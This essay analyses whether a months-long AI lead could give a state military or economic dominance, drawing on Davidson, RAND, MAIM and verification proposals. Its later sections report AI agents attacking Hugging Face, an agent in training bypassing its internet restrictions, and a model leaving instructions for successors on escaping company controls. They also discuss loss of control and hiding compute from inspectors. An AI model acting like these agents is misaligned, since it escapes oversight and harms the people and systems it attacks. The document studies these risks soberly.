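In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it improved military capability very suddenly and defeated nuclear deterrence. If capability improved gradually, rivals could keep up by developing their own AI, or they could interfere with the leader's project. Nuclear weapons can also deter an enemy that would win a war. Katzke and Futerman think the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk a major American city to do so. Without arguing that superintelligence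 will meet either condition, they say that anyone who wants the United States to race for it has to assume it will meet both, and that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead in AI would bring dominance. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Dominance may require a lead of many levels, such as level 30 against level 15, because a state at level 29 would have AI almost as good as a level 30 leader's for protecting its networks and hiding its missiles. Advocates of racing seem to assume that some level lets its owner dominate everyone below it, including a rival one level down.

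A six-month lead spans more levels when AI is improving faster, as in Gan's model, so Aschenbrenner's claim is most plausible late in a fast takeoff. Earlier, or in a slower takeoff, a follower six months behind could probably still keep the leader from becoming dominant.

The leader would also need large numbers of weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on how earlier general-purpose technologies affected military power. They infer from it that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, because military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has advanced slowly, so better AI may not soon make manufacturing these weapons much faster.

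### Submarines, missile defense and production time

Aschenbrenner expects a couple of years' lead in superintelligence to be decisive even against nuclear weapons. He thinks better sensors and analysis could find mobile missile launchers and the quietest submarines, and that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces on land. Robot factories could then make thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. He offers no engineering estimates for these predictions.

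An attacker has to find all of an enemy's submarines, not just most of them. Suppose a country keeps five missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all five only 59 percent of the time. To succeed 95 percent of the time, it needs a 99 percent chance against each submarine. But the chances might not be independent, because a new way of detecting one submarine could expose every other submarine of the same design. The attacker's chance of destroying all five would then be much higher than 59 percent.

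AI could help with part of this search almost at once, by getting more out of the data that existing sensors collect. New sensors would take longer, because someone has to build them and spread them across an ocean. Meanwhile, the follower could use its own AI to look for the signals that give its submarines away. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that a nuclear state could move toward hair-trigger alert merely because it believes a rival can find its weapons. The leader might therefore raise the risk of nuclear war long before it could be confident of winning one.

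Missile defense would have to be almost perfect. Aschenbrenner gives the example of an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent. Against 300 nuclear warheads, a defense with the same success rate would let three through on average and have only a 5 percent chance of stopping them all. To raise that chance to 90 percent, it would need a more than 99.96 percent chance of stopping each warhead.

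A defender could reach that figure by firing many interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor had a 50 percent chance of success, firing 12 per warhead, or 3,600 in total, would give a 93 percent chance of stopping all 300. Twelve per warhead is far fewer than the thousands per missile that Aschenbrenner imagines. But this calculation assumes that the interceptors fail independently, and a decoy that fools one may fool all 12.

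Combining a first strike with missile defense is more plausible than relying on missile defense alone. But if the strike destroyed 270 of the 300 warheads and the defense had a 99 percent chance of stopping each of the remaining 30, the attacker would still face about a 26 percent chance that at least one got through.

Production time matters most for the drones. Going from a million drones to a billion takes ten doublings. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that factories, robots and other physical capital would take about a year to double just after AI matches human ability. Ten doublings would take about ten years at that rate, or ten months if physical capital doubled every month.

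The same doubling times determine how large an advantage in weapons a six-month lead produces. If two countries start with equal factories and one begins its expansion six months before the other, it will have 1.4 times as many drones if production doubles every year, and 64 times as many if production doubles every month. A lead of months could be decisive if factories multiplied extremely fast, or if the leader could win with cyberattacks and the weapons it already had. Otherwise, the leader would probably need years to build a force that could disarm a nuclear power.

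### How a fixed time lead can become a much larger economy

A country might also come to dominate by outgrowing everyone else, without attacking anyone. This doesn't happen under ordinary exponential growth. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's, it stays eight times as large when both grow at the same rate.

Davidson argues that AI able to do all mental and physical work could change this. A country could spend its output on chips and robots, then spend some of what they produce on more chips and robots. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

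He illustrates the argument with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k determines how strongly output speeds up growth. If the leader starts with an output of 2, the follower starts with 1, and k is 0.05, the leader's economy initially grows by 10 percent a year and the follower's by 5 percent. The table compares this with ordinary growth in which both economies double every ten years.

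| Year | Leader, ordinary growth | Follower, ordinary growth | Ratio | Leader, accelerating growth | Follower, accelerating growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 200 | 2.0 | 101 |

*An illustration with invented starting values, no trade and no copying.*

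In both cases the follower is exactly ten years behind, since it reaches an output of 2 in year 10. Under ordinary growth, the leader always has twice the follower's output, but under accelerating growth that ratio keeps rising. The equation for accelerating growth gives the leader infinite output in year 10, so it applies only until physical limits slow growth.

A shorter lead needs faster growth to have the same effect. If the follower follows the same growth curve six months behind, the leader's economy is twice as large as the follower's when the leader's next doubling will take three months, and seven times as large when it will take two weeks. Davidson thinks both AI labor and physical infrastructure could eventually double within weeks, but only as technology approaches its limits.

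### Trade, copying and physical resources

The equation leaves out trade between countries. Countries that trade grow together, so Davidson thinks the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of one country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it, provided they had the same AI. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

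The leader in AI might come to dominate the world economy. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Davidson calculates that a similar gain, roughly an eightfold growth of the US economy relative to everyone else's, would give the United States about 70 percent of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country can make everything it needs, as the chip industry shows. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts output everywhere to a third. A country with more than half of world output would keep its share and could still pull ahead. Regaining its earlier output would take about 19 months if its economy doubled every year, which would be a serious setback, but only 11 days if it doubled every week. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to bargain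 for terms that preserved its lead.

Davidson is more worried about copying, because the leader has to invent new technology while others can buy a robot and take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their services abroad. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany, where the government could tax the output. If several American companies competed for the business, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit.

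The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose income and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson therefore concludes that a country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies are most likely to attempt this together, by extending their controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian rivals.

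An economic lead may also be temporary, because the leader will eventually reach the limits of what technology can do and other countries can then catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it is still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be very hard to overtake. He doesn't know whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim much more than 60 percent of those resources. If it couldn't, claiming them would preserve an existing lead but not create one.

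Even an enormous economy might not give a country power over its nuclear-armed rivals. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either. Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to defend itself depended largely on its size. Winter-Levy argued that this is no longer true of a state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. One could reply that a country whose economy dwarfed the rest of the world's would eventually find a way to disarm its rivals, but it would still have to overcome all the difficulties with submarines and missile defense.

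### Whether a six-month lead would be enough

Kokotajlo thought Davidson had overestimated how quickly other countries could copy the leader. He argued that if AI made the leader's progress 100 times as fast, human engineers abroad would still take months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson had assumed that those engineers would also have good AI, which would speed up copying as well as invention.

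They came closer to agreeing when they considered a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo noted that when the leader's algorithms are improving 100 times as fast as they would without AI, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI that matches the best human researchers. Davidson thought the leader's advantage might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who think four times as fast and are much smarter. He accepted that a country relying on AI six months old might copy the leader too slowly to catch up.

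They still disagreed about whether the industrial expansion would overlap with the software takeoff or follow it. Davidson pointed out that AI software can't keep improving rapidly forever. When progress slows, the follower will soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If most of the new factories and robots have yet to be built by then, the follower still has years to compete.

Kokotajlo agreed that in this case a lagging country might nearly catch up. But he expects the leader to start building robots and factories while its software is still improving. By the time the follower has made up the six months, he thinks the leader could have more than half of the world's useful output and be able to cut the follower off.

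The American economy would have to triple relative to the rest of the world's to go from a quarter of world output to half. If it had six months to do so and the rest of the world's economy did not grow, it would have to double about every 3.8 months. At Davidson's original estimate of one doubling a year, its share would reach only about 32 percent in that time. Overlap therefore helps Kokotajlo's case only if factories and robots can multiply very quickly during those months. Davidson thought it was hard to know whether physical capital would double in under three months so soon after the software takeoff. He considered such fast doubling more plausible if takeoff came later, because robotics would have had more time to improve.

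Existing companies could slow the leader down. ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson replied that ASML had built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, so replacing it would take months even with much better AI. That delay would use up a large part of a six-month lead.

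Kokotajlo went further, arguing that even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world if it had a six-month lead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He first imagined Israel with 5 percent of the world's compute and the United States with more than ten times as much, but he dropped those numbers because he thought America's compute would let it catch up quickly. So even in his view, a time lead may not last if the follower has far more chips.

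Davidson also asked whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. He put the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled its capital once a year instead, that would take nine years.

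After the exchange with Kokotajlo, he found this more plausible, though he would still bet against it. He now thought the most plausible version involved a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital and robots that could double their number in about a month when the software takeoff ended. Going from $250 billion to $400 trillion takes almost 11 doublings, so at one doubling a month it would take almost 11 months, longer than the six-month lead. To fit within the lead, the doublings would have to keep getting shorter, as Davidson assumed.

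### RAND's model of economic dominance

Davidson's equation describes only one kind of feedback, from output to growth. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* models several kinds at once. It compares a leader and a follower on how good their AI is, how much work it does in their economies, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI is used more widely, and that use provides experience that improves it. A richer country can also buy more hardware. But the follower can narrow the gaps by copying technology, adopting AI more widely and building its own data centers.

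The leader can get further ahead in three ways. The simplest is what RAND calls an intelligence explosion, in which a gap in AI quality leads to a larger gap, much as in the software feedback loop.

The "development flywheel" needs no such explosion. It starts when the feedback between using AI and improving it outweighs the follower's ability to catch up:

(effect of use on quality) × (effect of quality on use) > (rate at which the quality gap closes) × (rate at which the gap in use closes)

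Suppose the quality gap would close by itself at a rate of 0.15 a year and the gap in use at 0.20. The product of these rates is 0.03. If each effect on the left is 0.20, their product is 0.04, and the gaps grow. If each is 0.15, their product is 0.0225, and the gaps close. A fairly small change in how much AI learns from use can therefore determine whether a lead lasts.

In the "hardware moat", a shortage of hardware limits how much AI each country can use. The leader spends its higher income on more hardware, uses more AI, learns from it and becomes richer still. Suppose the quality gap would again close at 0.15 a year and the hardware gap at 0.20. In the version of the model where investment responds quickly, the result depends on how strongly an income lead speeds up hardware investment. RAND's measure of this ranges from 0.003, which corresponds to spending about 0.3 percent of GDP a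 year on AI infrastructure, to 0.10, which represents wartime mobilization at 10 percent of GDP. For the gaps to grow, the effect of use on quality has to exceed 0.45 if the measure is 0.05, but only 0.15 if it is 0.10.

RAND ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with random values for most of these rates. The leader began with a temporary head start of three months to two years. The table shows how often the leader's income became at least 100 times the follower's. If their incomes started equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for all 20 years to reach that ratio.

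| Leader's head start | Investment responds quickly | Investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

*Share of RAND's simulations in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.*

A longer head start made the lead larger but had little effect on how often it eventually disappeared, which happened in only 20 to 24 percent of the simulations. In the rest, the lead kept growing, though sometimes slowly. In simulations where it did not reach 100-fold, the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years.

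An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap. The hardware moat produced another 80. The flywheel by itself produced only two, because AI use usually outgrew the available hardware before the flywheel had made the gap very large. According to RAND's summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

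RAND also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest response both slowed the leader's AI research and restricted its hardware. Without an intelligence explosion, this response prevented 93 percent of the 100-fold gaps that would otherwise have arisen, but with one it prevented only 12 percent.

### What drives RAND's results

These percentages depend heavily on the range of values RAND allowed. For the feedback that produces an intelligence explosion, RAND drew a number between −0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. Any value above zero means the quality gap feeds itself, so about 62 percent of the simulations should start that way. Of those, roughly 78 percent reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of the others. Someone who thought such feedback had only a 20 percent chance of occurring would therefore expect a 100-fold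 gap about 20 percent of the time, instead of the 51 percent average across RAND's simulations.

The upper limit of 0.5 also rests on judgment. RAND started from an estimate that improvements in AI software are equivalent to doubling compute every six months. It then assumed that automated research would make software improve four times as fast, that half of the progress would affect the quality of AI in the economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would remain after the follower had copied what it could. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2.

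The model also keeps this feedback at the same strength for 20 years. At a strength of 0.5, a leader whose AI is twice as good as the follower's would have AI about 170 times as good after four years, even without gains from wider use or more hardware. Davidson and Houlden, by contrast, expect improvements to become harder as software approaches its limits. RAND notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the leader might end up with a very large but stable advantage instead of one that kept growing.

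RAND had no historical evidence for how much AI will learn from wider use, or how much improvements in AI will increase that use, so it tested a range from no effect to a very strong one. It also assumed that AI can replace people in every job, that both countries can control their AI, and that no third country intervenes. In an appendix, RAND relaxes the assumption about jobs and finds that dominance is still possible, though wider use of AI then adds less to output.

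The simulations are therefore poor evidence about how likely economic dominance is. They are more useful for showing how it could happen without an intelligence explosion, particularly through hardware. RAND warns that its model measures income, not military power, so even a 100-fold gap in income would not address Winter-Levy's objection about nuclear weapons.

### Chips as a workforce

In RAND's model, a country can't use more AI than its hardware can run, so compute is valuable for reasons that have little to do with research. Even if two countries have the same AI system, the one with more chips can run more copies of it to write software, design machines and manage factories.

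How much this matters depends on how much work each chip can do. Suppose the leader has 100 million human workers and 38 million H100-equivalents, while the follower has 400 million workers and 4.6 million H100-equivalents. The chip counts are the earlier estimates for the United States and China at the end of 2026. Suppose also that AI can do any job and that every chip runs the same model equally well.

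| Human workers each chip replaces | Leader's total workforce | Follower's total workforce | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 million | 405 million | 0.3 times |
| 10 | 480 million | 446 million | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 3.9 billion | 860 million | 4.5 times |

*An illustration that counts people and AI workers together. The numbers of human workers are invented.*

The follower has the larger workforce until each chip can replace about nine people. Beyond that point, the leader's advantage approaches the ratio of the two countries' chips, about eight to one. Better software could take both countries past this point without any change in how many chips they have. If both got the same improvement at the same time, the country with more chips would gain more.

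Output grows more slowly than the workforce, because workers also need factories and equipment. RAND assumes that capital accounts for 30 percent of income. With equal factories and equipment, a workforce 4.5 times as large would then produce about 2.9 times as much. The advantage would be smaller if AI could do office work but not physical work, or if the follower had more factories and robots. China's H20 chips, which are good at running models, would also narrow the gap.

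In the scenario where Davidson expects followers to catch up, the software takeoff has ended and both sides have about equally good AI. The leader no longer gains much by using its chips for research, but it can use them to design factories, run companies and improve robots. If it has eight times as many chips as the follower, it has eight times as many AI workers for the industrial expansion. The follower can steal or copy the leader's model in a day, but it would need years to build that many chips.

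A hardware advantage could also favor China. RAND's summary says that China is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology at scale, so it might gain an economic advantage without having the best models. It would first have to solve its chip shortage. If it did so when software was no longer improving much, its factories and power plants would let it use its chips more fully than a country short of both could.

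A compute lead helps less against a nuclear deterrent. The follower can keep a few submarines hidden with fewer AI workers than the leader has, as long as it has enough of these workers, and good enough AI, to make the leader doubt that it could find every submarine.

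## How sabotage, delay and agreements can cancel a lead

The growth equations assume that both sides keep doing research until one of them finishes. But a follower could attack the leader's data centers, and a leader could stop to check whether its AI is safe. The leader could also lose control of its AI, or the two sides could agree to slow down.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would do nothing while a rival built superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI, and the AI itself would threaten everyone if it didn't. Other states would therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

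An attacker would start with spying and covert sabotage. Hackers or bribed insiders could corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than its makers expected. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, the attacker could launch an open cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

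### Whether the follower would see the danger in time

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter fully autonomous AI research. Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while AI has no equally clear line. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a leader can approach full automation in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, so a rival can't easily tell which the developer is aiming for.

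Anthropic's case supports the critics. Even with inside access, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company had sped up, and Anthropic changed its own assessment within a day. A foreign intelligence service would find the speedup even harder to estimate.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that deterrence can work without an exact threshold for retaliation. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. States could also explain their limits in regular talks, or show them through small early attacks. But vague threats probably work better against a sudden, visible act, such as causing a blackout, than against research that advances gradually and in secret.

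Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think states could demand them by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would have to threaten an attack over activity it cannot see without inspections. It could threaten something else of value, but that would look more like blackmail than self-defense.

Some critics expect automated research to produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts of 9 to 18 months would give a follower time to act, especially if it had already broken into the leader's systems. In a three-month takeoff, however, the follower's spies would have to recognize what was happening and persuade their government to take an enormous risk within a few weeks.

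A very slow takeoff also weakens the case for sabotage. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China would have no need to attack if it expected to stay close behind, perhaps by stealing the leader's models. It would have more reason to attack if it had too few chips to compete even with the same model. A large compute lead could therefore make sabotage more likely, and the sabotage could cancel the lead.

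### Whether an attack would stop the leader

Hendrycks and colleagues say that no current defense can protect above-ground data centers from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Recent buildings at Huawei's Horinger site took about two years, so an underground equivalent might take six to ten. A leader would have to start digging years before the onset of automated AI research, and its rivals could threaten the site during construction.

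Spreading the work over many sites is a quicker defense against sabotage. Copies of an AI researcher and most of their experiments can run in different cities. Colossus 2, the world's largest data center, has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips, only 3 percent of the American stock. To cancel a sevenfold lead in chips, an attacker would have to destroy six-sevenths of the leader's chips.

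Destroying half of the leader's chips would slow its research by only 29 percent if λ, the measure of diminishing returns, is 0.5. If the power supply survived and new chips kept arriving at the rate that had been increasing the stock 2.5-fold a year, the leader would replace the lost chips in about five months. A single company is an easier target. If OpenAI lost 55 percent of its compute, its projected 2.2-fold advantage over a pooled Chinese project would disappear, unless other American companies lent it compute.

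MIRI also expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often slow each other's projects through sabotage but do not halt them.

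Delaying the leader by five months would still help a follower that is six to nine months behind a great deal. But the leader could retaliate, and China's compute may be easier to attack than that of the United States. Even without a military attack, the United States could cut off the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If both sides attacked, China might end up with an even smaller share of the remaining chips.

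Hendrycks and Khoja describe a different objection from researchers at RAND. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses what sabotage would have taken, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the state to spend money on protection, and might push it toward safer methods if rivals attacked only the riskiest research. That would slow the race and perhaps make it safer, but would not end it.

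Better computer security could make the standoff more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very hard to hack or secretly sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes. The leader is likely to reach that level of security first, because it has the best AI for finding weaknesses in its own systems. The follower would then have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and accepting its lead.

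Delaney puts the chance that this dynamic will slow AI by at least six months at about 25 percent. He bases this on three personal judgments: a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China will then attack, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. But the first two figures imply a 42 percent chance of such a delay whether or not the United States backs down, because he counts China as attacking only if the attacks themselves set the United States back six months.

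### Spending the lead on safety

A leader may also slow itself down. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading company, OpenBrain, finds evidence in October 2027 that its newest AI, Agent-4, is working against it, while the Chinese project is only months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has an ending for each choice. If they keep using it, AI eventually kills nearly everyone. If they slow down, OpenBrain builds a safer successor and stays ahead of China, partly because the government gives it the chips of its American competitors.

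Ordinary safety rules would shrink a lead far less than a halt would. Astral Codex Ten considers laws that make AI companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. It estimates that the tests might cost a company $25 million, or 0.1 percent of a $25 billion training run. People at AI laboratories suggested that paperwork, staff and delays would raise the total to about 1 percent. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1 percent. Together, these rules would reduce a tenfold American compute advantage to about 9.8 times.

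Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the rules would shorten the United States' lead by three to six days. Even rules that doubled the cost of training would shorten it by only four to seven months. Astral Codex Ten warns that selling China advanced chips could cut the advantage in new compute to about twofold, which would eventually shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months.

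Those figures do not cover pauses, which delay the leader however many chips it has. Several occurred in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

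OpenAI went further in September, pausing most training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests.

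A two-week pause uses up 5 to 8 percent of a lead of six to nine months, and a six-week pause would use up less than a quarter. The United States probably lost less time than the length of the pauses suggests, because each covered only part of one company's work and other American companies carried on. The measured gap with China seems to have widened during the same months. Shelving a release may even help the leader, because rivals then have no new model to distill.

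A pause would delay the leader less near the start of takeoff than near the end if the leader kept adding chips during it. In the earlier case, where the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and takeoff would last 12 months, a three-month pause at the start delays the finish by only 1.9 months, because the leader resumes with more chips. The same pause after nine months delays it by 2.7 months. But the later pause might be more useful, because the most dangerous systems would exist by then and researchers could study them.

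How long a leader can delay and still finish first depends mainly on how much of its lead survives copying. In the earlier calculation, which assumed no copying, a leader with seven times its rival's compute could spend up to 12 months on safety during a one-year takeoff and still finish first. With only 2.2 times the compute of a pooled Chinese project, it could spend just four months. If a rival stole the leader's model, it could eliminate either margin immediately.

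*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, Institute for Progress, 2026) proposes that the United States lengthen its lead to gain more time for safety. It estimates that tighter chip controls, less distillation and better security could extend the lead from about eight months to more than two years in the best case. The plan works only if companies use the extra time for safety, even though competition with one another gives them reason to keep advancing their AI.

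### If nobody controls the leader's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that let AI run its own research at full speed would probably lose control of it. They give no calculation, but they argue that safeguards are unreliable even for current systems and that nobody can safely rehearse the later stages of takeoff. If they are right, the leader's compute would help the AI instead of the leader. A larger stock of chips would make the loss of control worse, because more copies of the AI could run.

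The Hugging Face attack was a small version of this problem. OpenAI had meant to keep some 1,200 agents isolated, but METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended. If AI made research ten times faster, a week's delay would span ten weeks of progress at the old pace. OpenAI could still shut these agents down, but it might not be able to shut down much more capable ones. Fist and colleagues mention a report that an OpenAI model had left instructions for later models on how to escape the company's controls. They worry about what such a model might do if it were in charge of designing its successor.

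A leader could lose much of its advantage simply because it did not trust its AI. If it kept people in charge of half of its research tasks, then by Tadepalli's estimates, extra chips would stop helping it long before they stopped helping a follower that let AI do 90 percent of the tasks. A reckless follower could overtake a careful leader this way, but would run a greater risk of losing control of its AI.

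Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies are less careful. Anthropic, which competes with them, says that only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, while American models complied with 8 percent. These results concern misuse by customers more than loss of control, and the worst known incidents in 2026 of AI agents acting on their own happened at American companies.

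A race between two states also creates two chances of an accident. If each state independently accepted a 10 percent risk of losing control of its AI, the chance of at least one loss of control would be 19 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast double-digit risks like these with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project, when scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

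### What each side would want from an agreement

Both states could reduce these dangers by slowing down together, but each would gain or lose depending on what they agreed to limit. The table assumes that the United States has about eight times as much compute as China, based on the estimates used here for the end of 2026.

| What the two states limit | What happens to the American lead |
|---|---|
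| Chips, at each country's present total | The United States keeps eight times the compute |
| Chips, with the same ceiling for both | The lead in compute ends when China reaches the ceiling |
| How capable AI may become | China catches up in capability, but the United States can run more copies |
| Automated AI research only | The United States can use its extra chips for everything else |

The United States would do well under a freeze on chips or a limit on automated research. Fist and colleagues propose something close to a limit on research. Under their proposal, if automated research became dangerous enough, the government would encourage companies to move staff and chips to safety work or to running AI for customers. They argue that this would spread the benefits of AI while making it safer. It would also favor the country with more chips, which could run about eight times as many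 AI workers in its economy.

China has reasons to sign an agreement early. It is losing access to foreign data centers and running out of foreign memory chips, and automated research could turn a lag of months into a much larger gap in capability. While it is only six to nine months behind, it can also offer the United States a pause of its own, which would make an American pause much safer.

But a freeze in 2027 would hold China's chip supply at about its worst point. If Chinese leaders expect their factories to catch up in the 2030s and doubt that takeoff will come before then, they do better by waiting. Whether they accept a freeze depends more on when they expect takeoff than on how dangerous they think AI is.

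Anthropic argues that talks on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, because a close race pressures companies and governments to skip precautions. A large lead gives the United States more room to compromise, but it also gives China more reason to fear that any agreement will make its inferiority permanent. MIRI doubts that either country would accept permanent inferiority. American promises of restraint may not reassure China, since nobody could enforce them once the United States had won. Delaney suggests training American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on itself.

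### What inspectors would have to show

Neither side would stop its research on trust alone. Inspectors would have to find nearly all the chips, because even a small hidden stock could support a lot of research. With λ at 0.5, a state that secretly kept using a tenth of its chips would still progress at about 32 percent of its full speed. In a year, it would gain the equivalent of almost four months of full-speed progress on a rival that had stopped.

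Analysts cannot count China's chips precisely. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute is more than five times the lower end, and nearly as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Satellites can spot a huge data center, but a cluster of 2,000 H100s might use only two or three megawatts, which makes it harder to find. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest updating the software built into chips so that the chips report their location. Measuring how long signals take to reach a chip from known places can locate it to within tens or hundreds of kilometers. The update would make new smuggling harder, but someone hiding older chips would have no reason to install it.

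Inspectors would also have to find out what the declared chips were doing. Fist and colleagues describe meters that record a data center's power use. Large training runs tend to use more power than running a finished model does, with large coordinated surges, although an operator might be able to disguise them. Automated researchers would be harder to detect because they are finished models, like the ones that serve customers, so a meter that could detect a large training run might miss a hundred thousand of them.

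Other methods would look more closely at the computations and code. An automatic system could rerun a small random sample of a data center's computations to check that they match what its owner declared, much as tax authorities audit a few returns. A trusted AI could inspect secret code, report only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then erase its memory. The owner would try to fool this AI, so its designers would have to keep improving it.

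The tools for verifying such agreements aren't ready, and by one optimistic count that Fist and colleagues cite, barely 50 people in the world work on them. Fist and colleagues want the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the industry to start a consortium, build a data center whose work outsiders can fully verify, and hold contests where teams try to cheat on mock agreements without being caught. Some limits may be impossible to check even in principle, such as a rule that allows reinforcement learning only if it makes AI safer. Until better tools exist, governments would have to rely on spies, intrusive inspections or shutting down whole data centers.

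### The proposals and talks of late 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. Amodei took up the idea on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

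Evaluators inside a company need not slow it much. Coordination among American companies would put their lead at greater risk, because China could catch up while they held back. With a lead of six to nine months, they could slow down for a while before they needed China to join. President Trump has shown little interest in making them slow down. The Associated Press quoted him in September as saying that the country is "not going to be putting on brakes".

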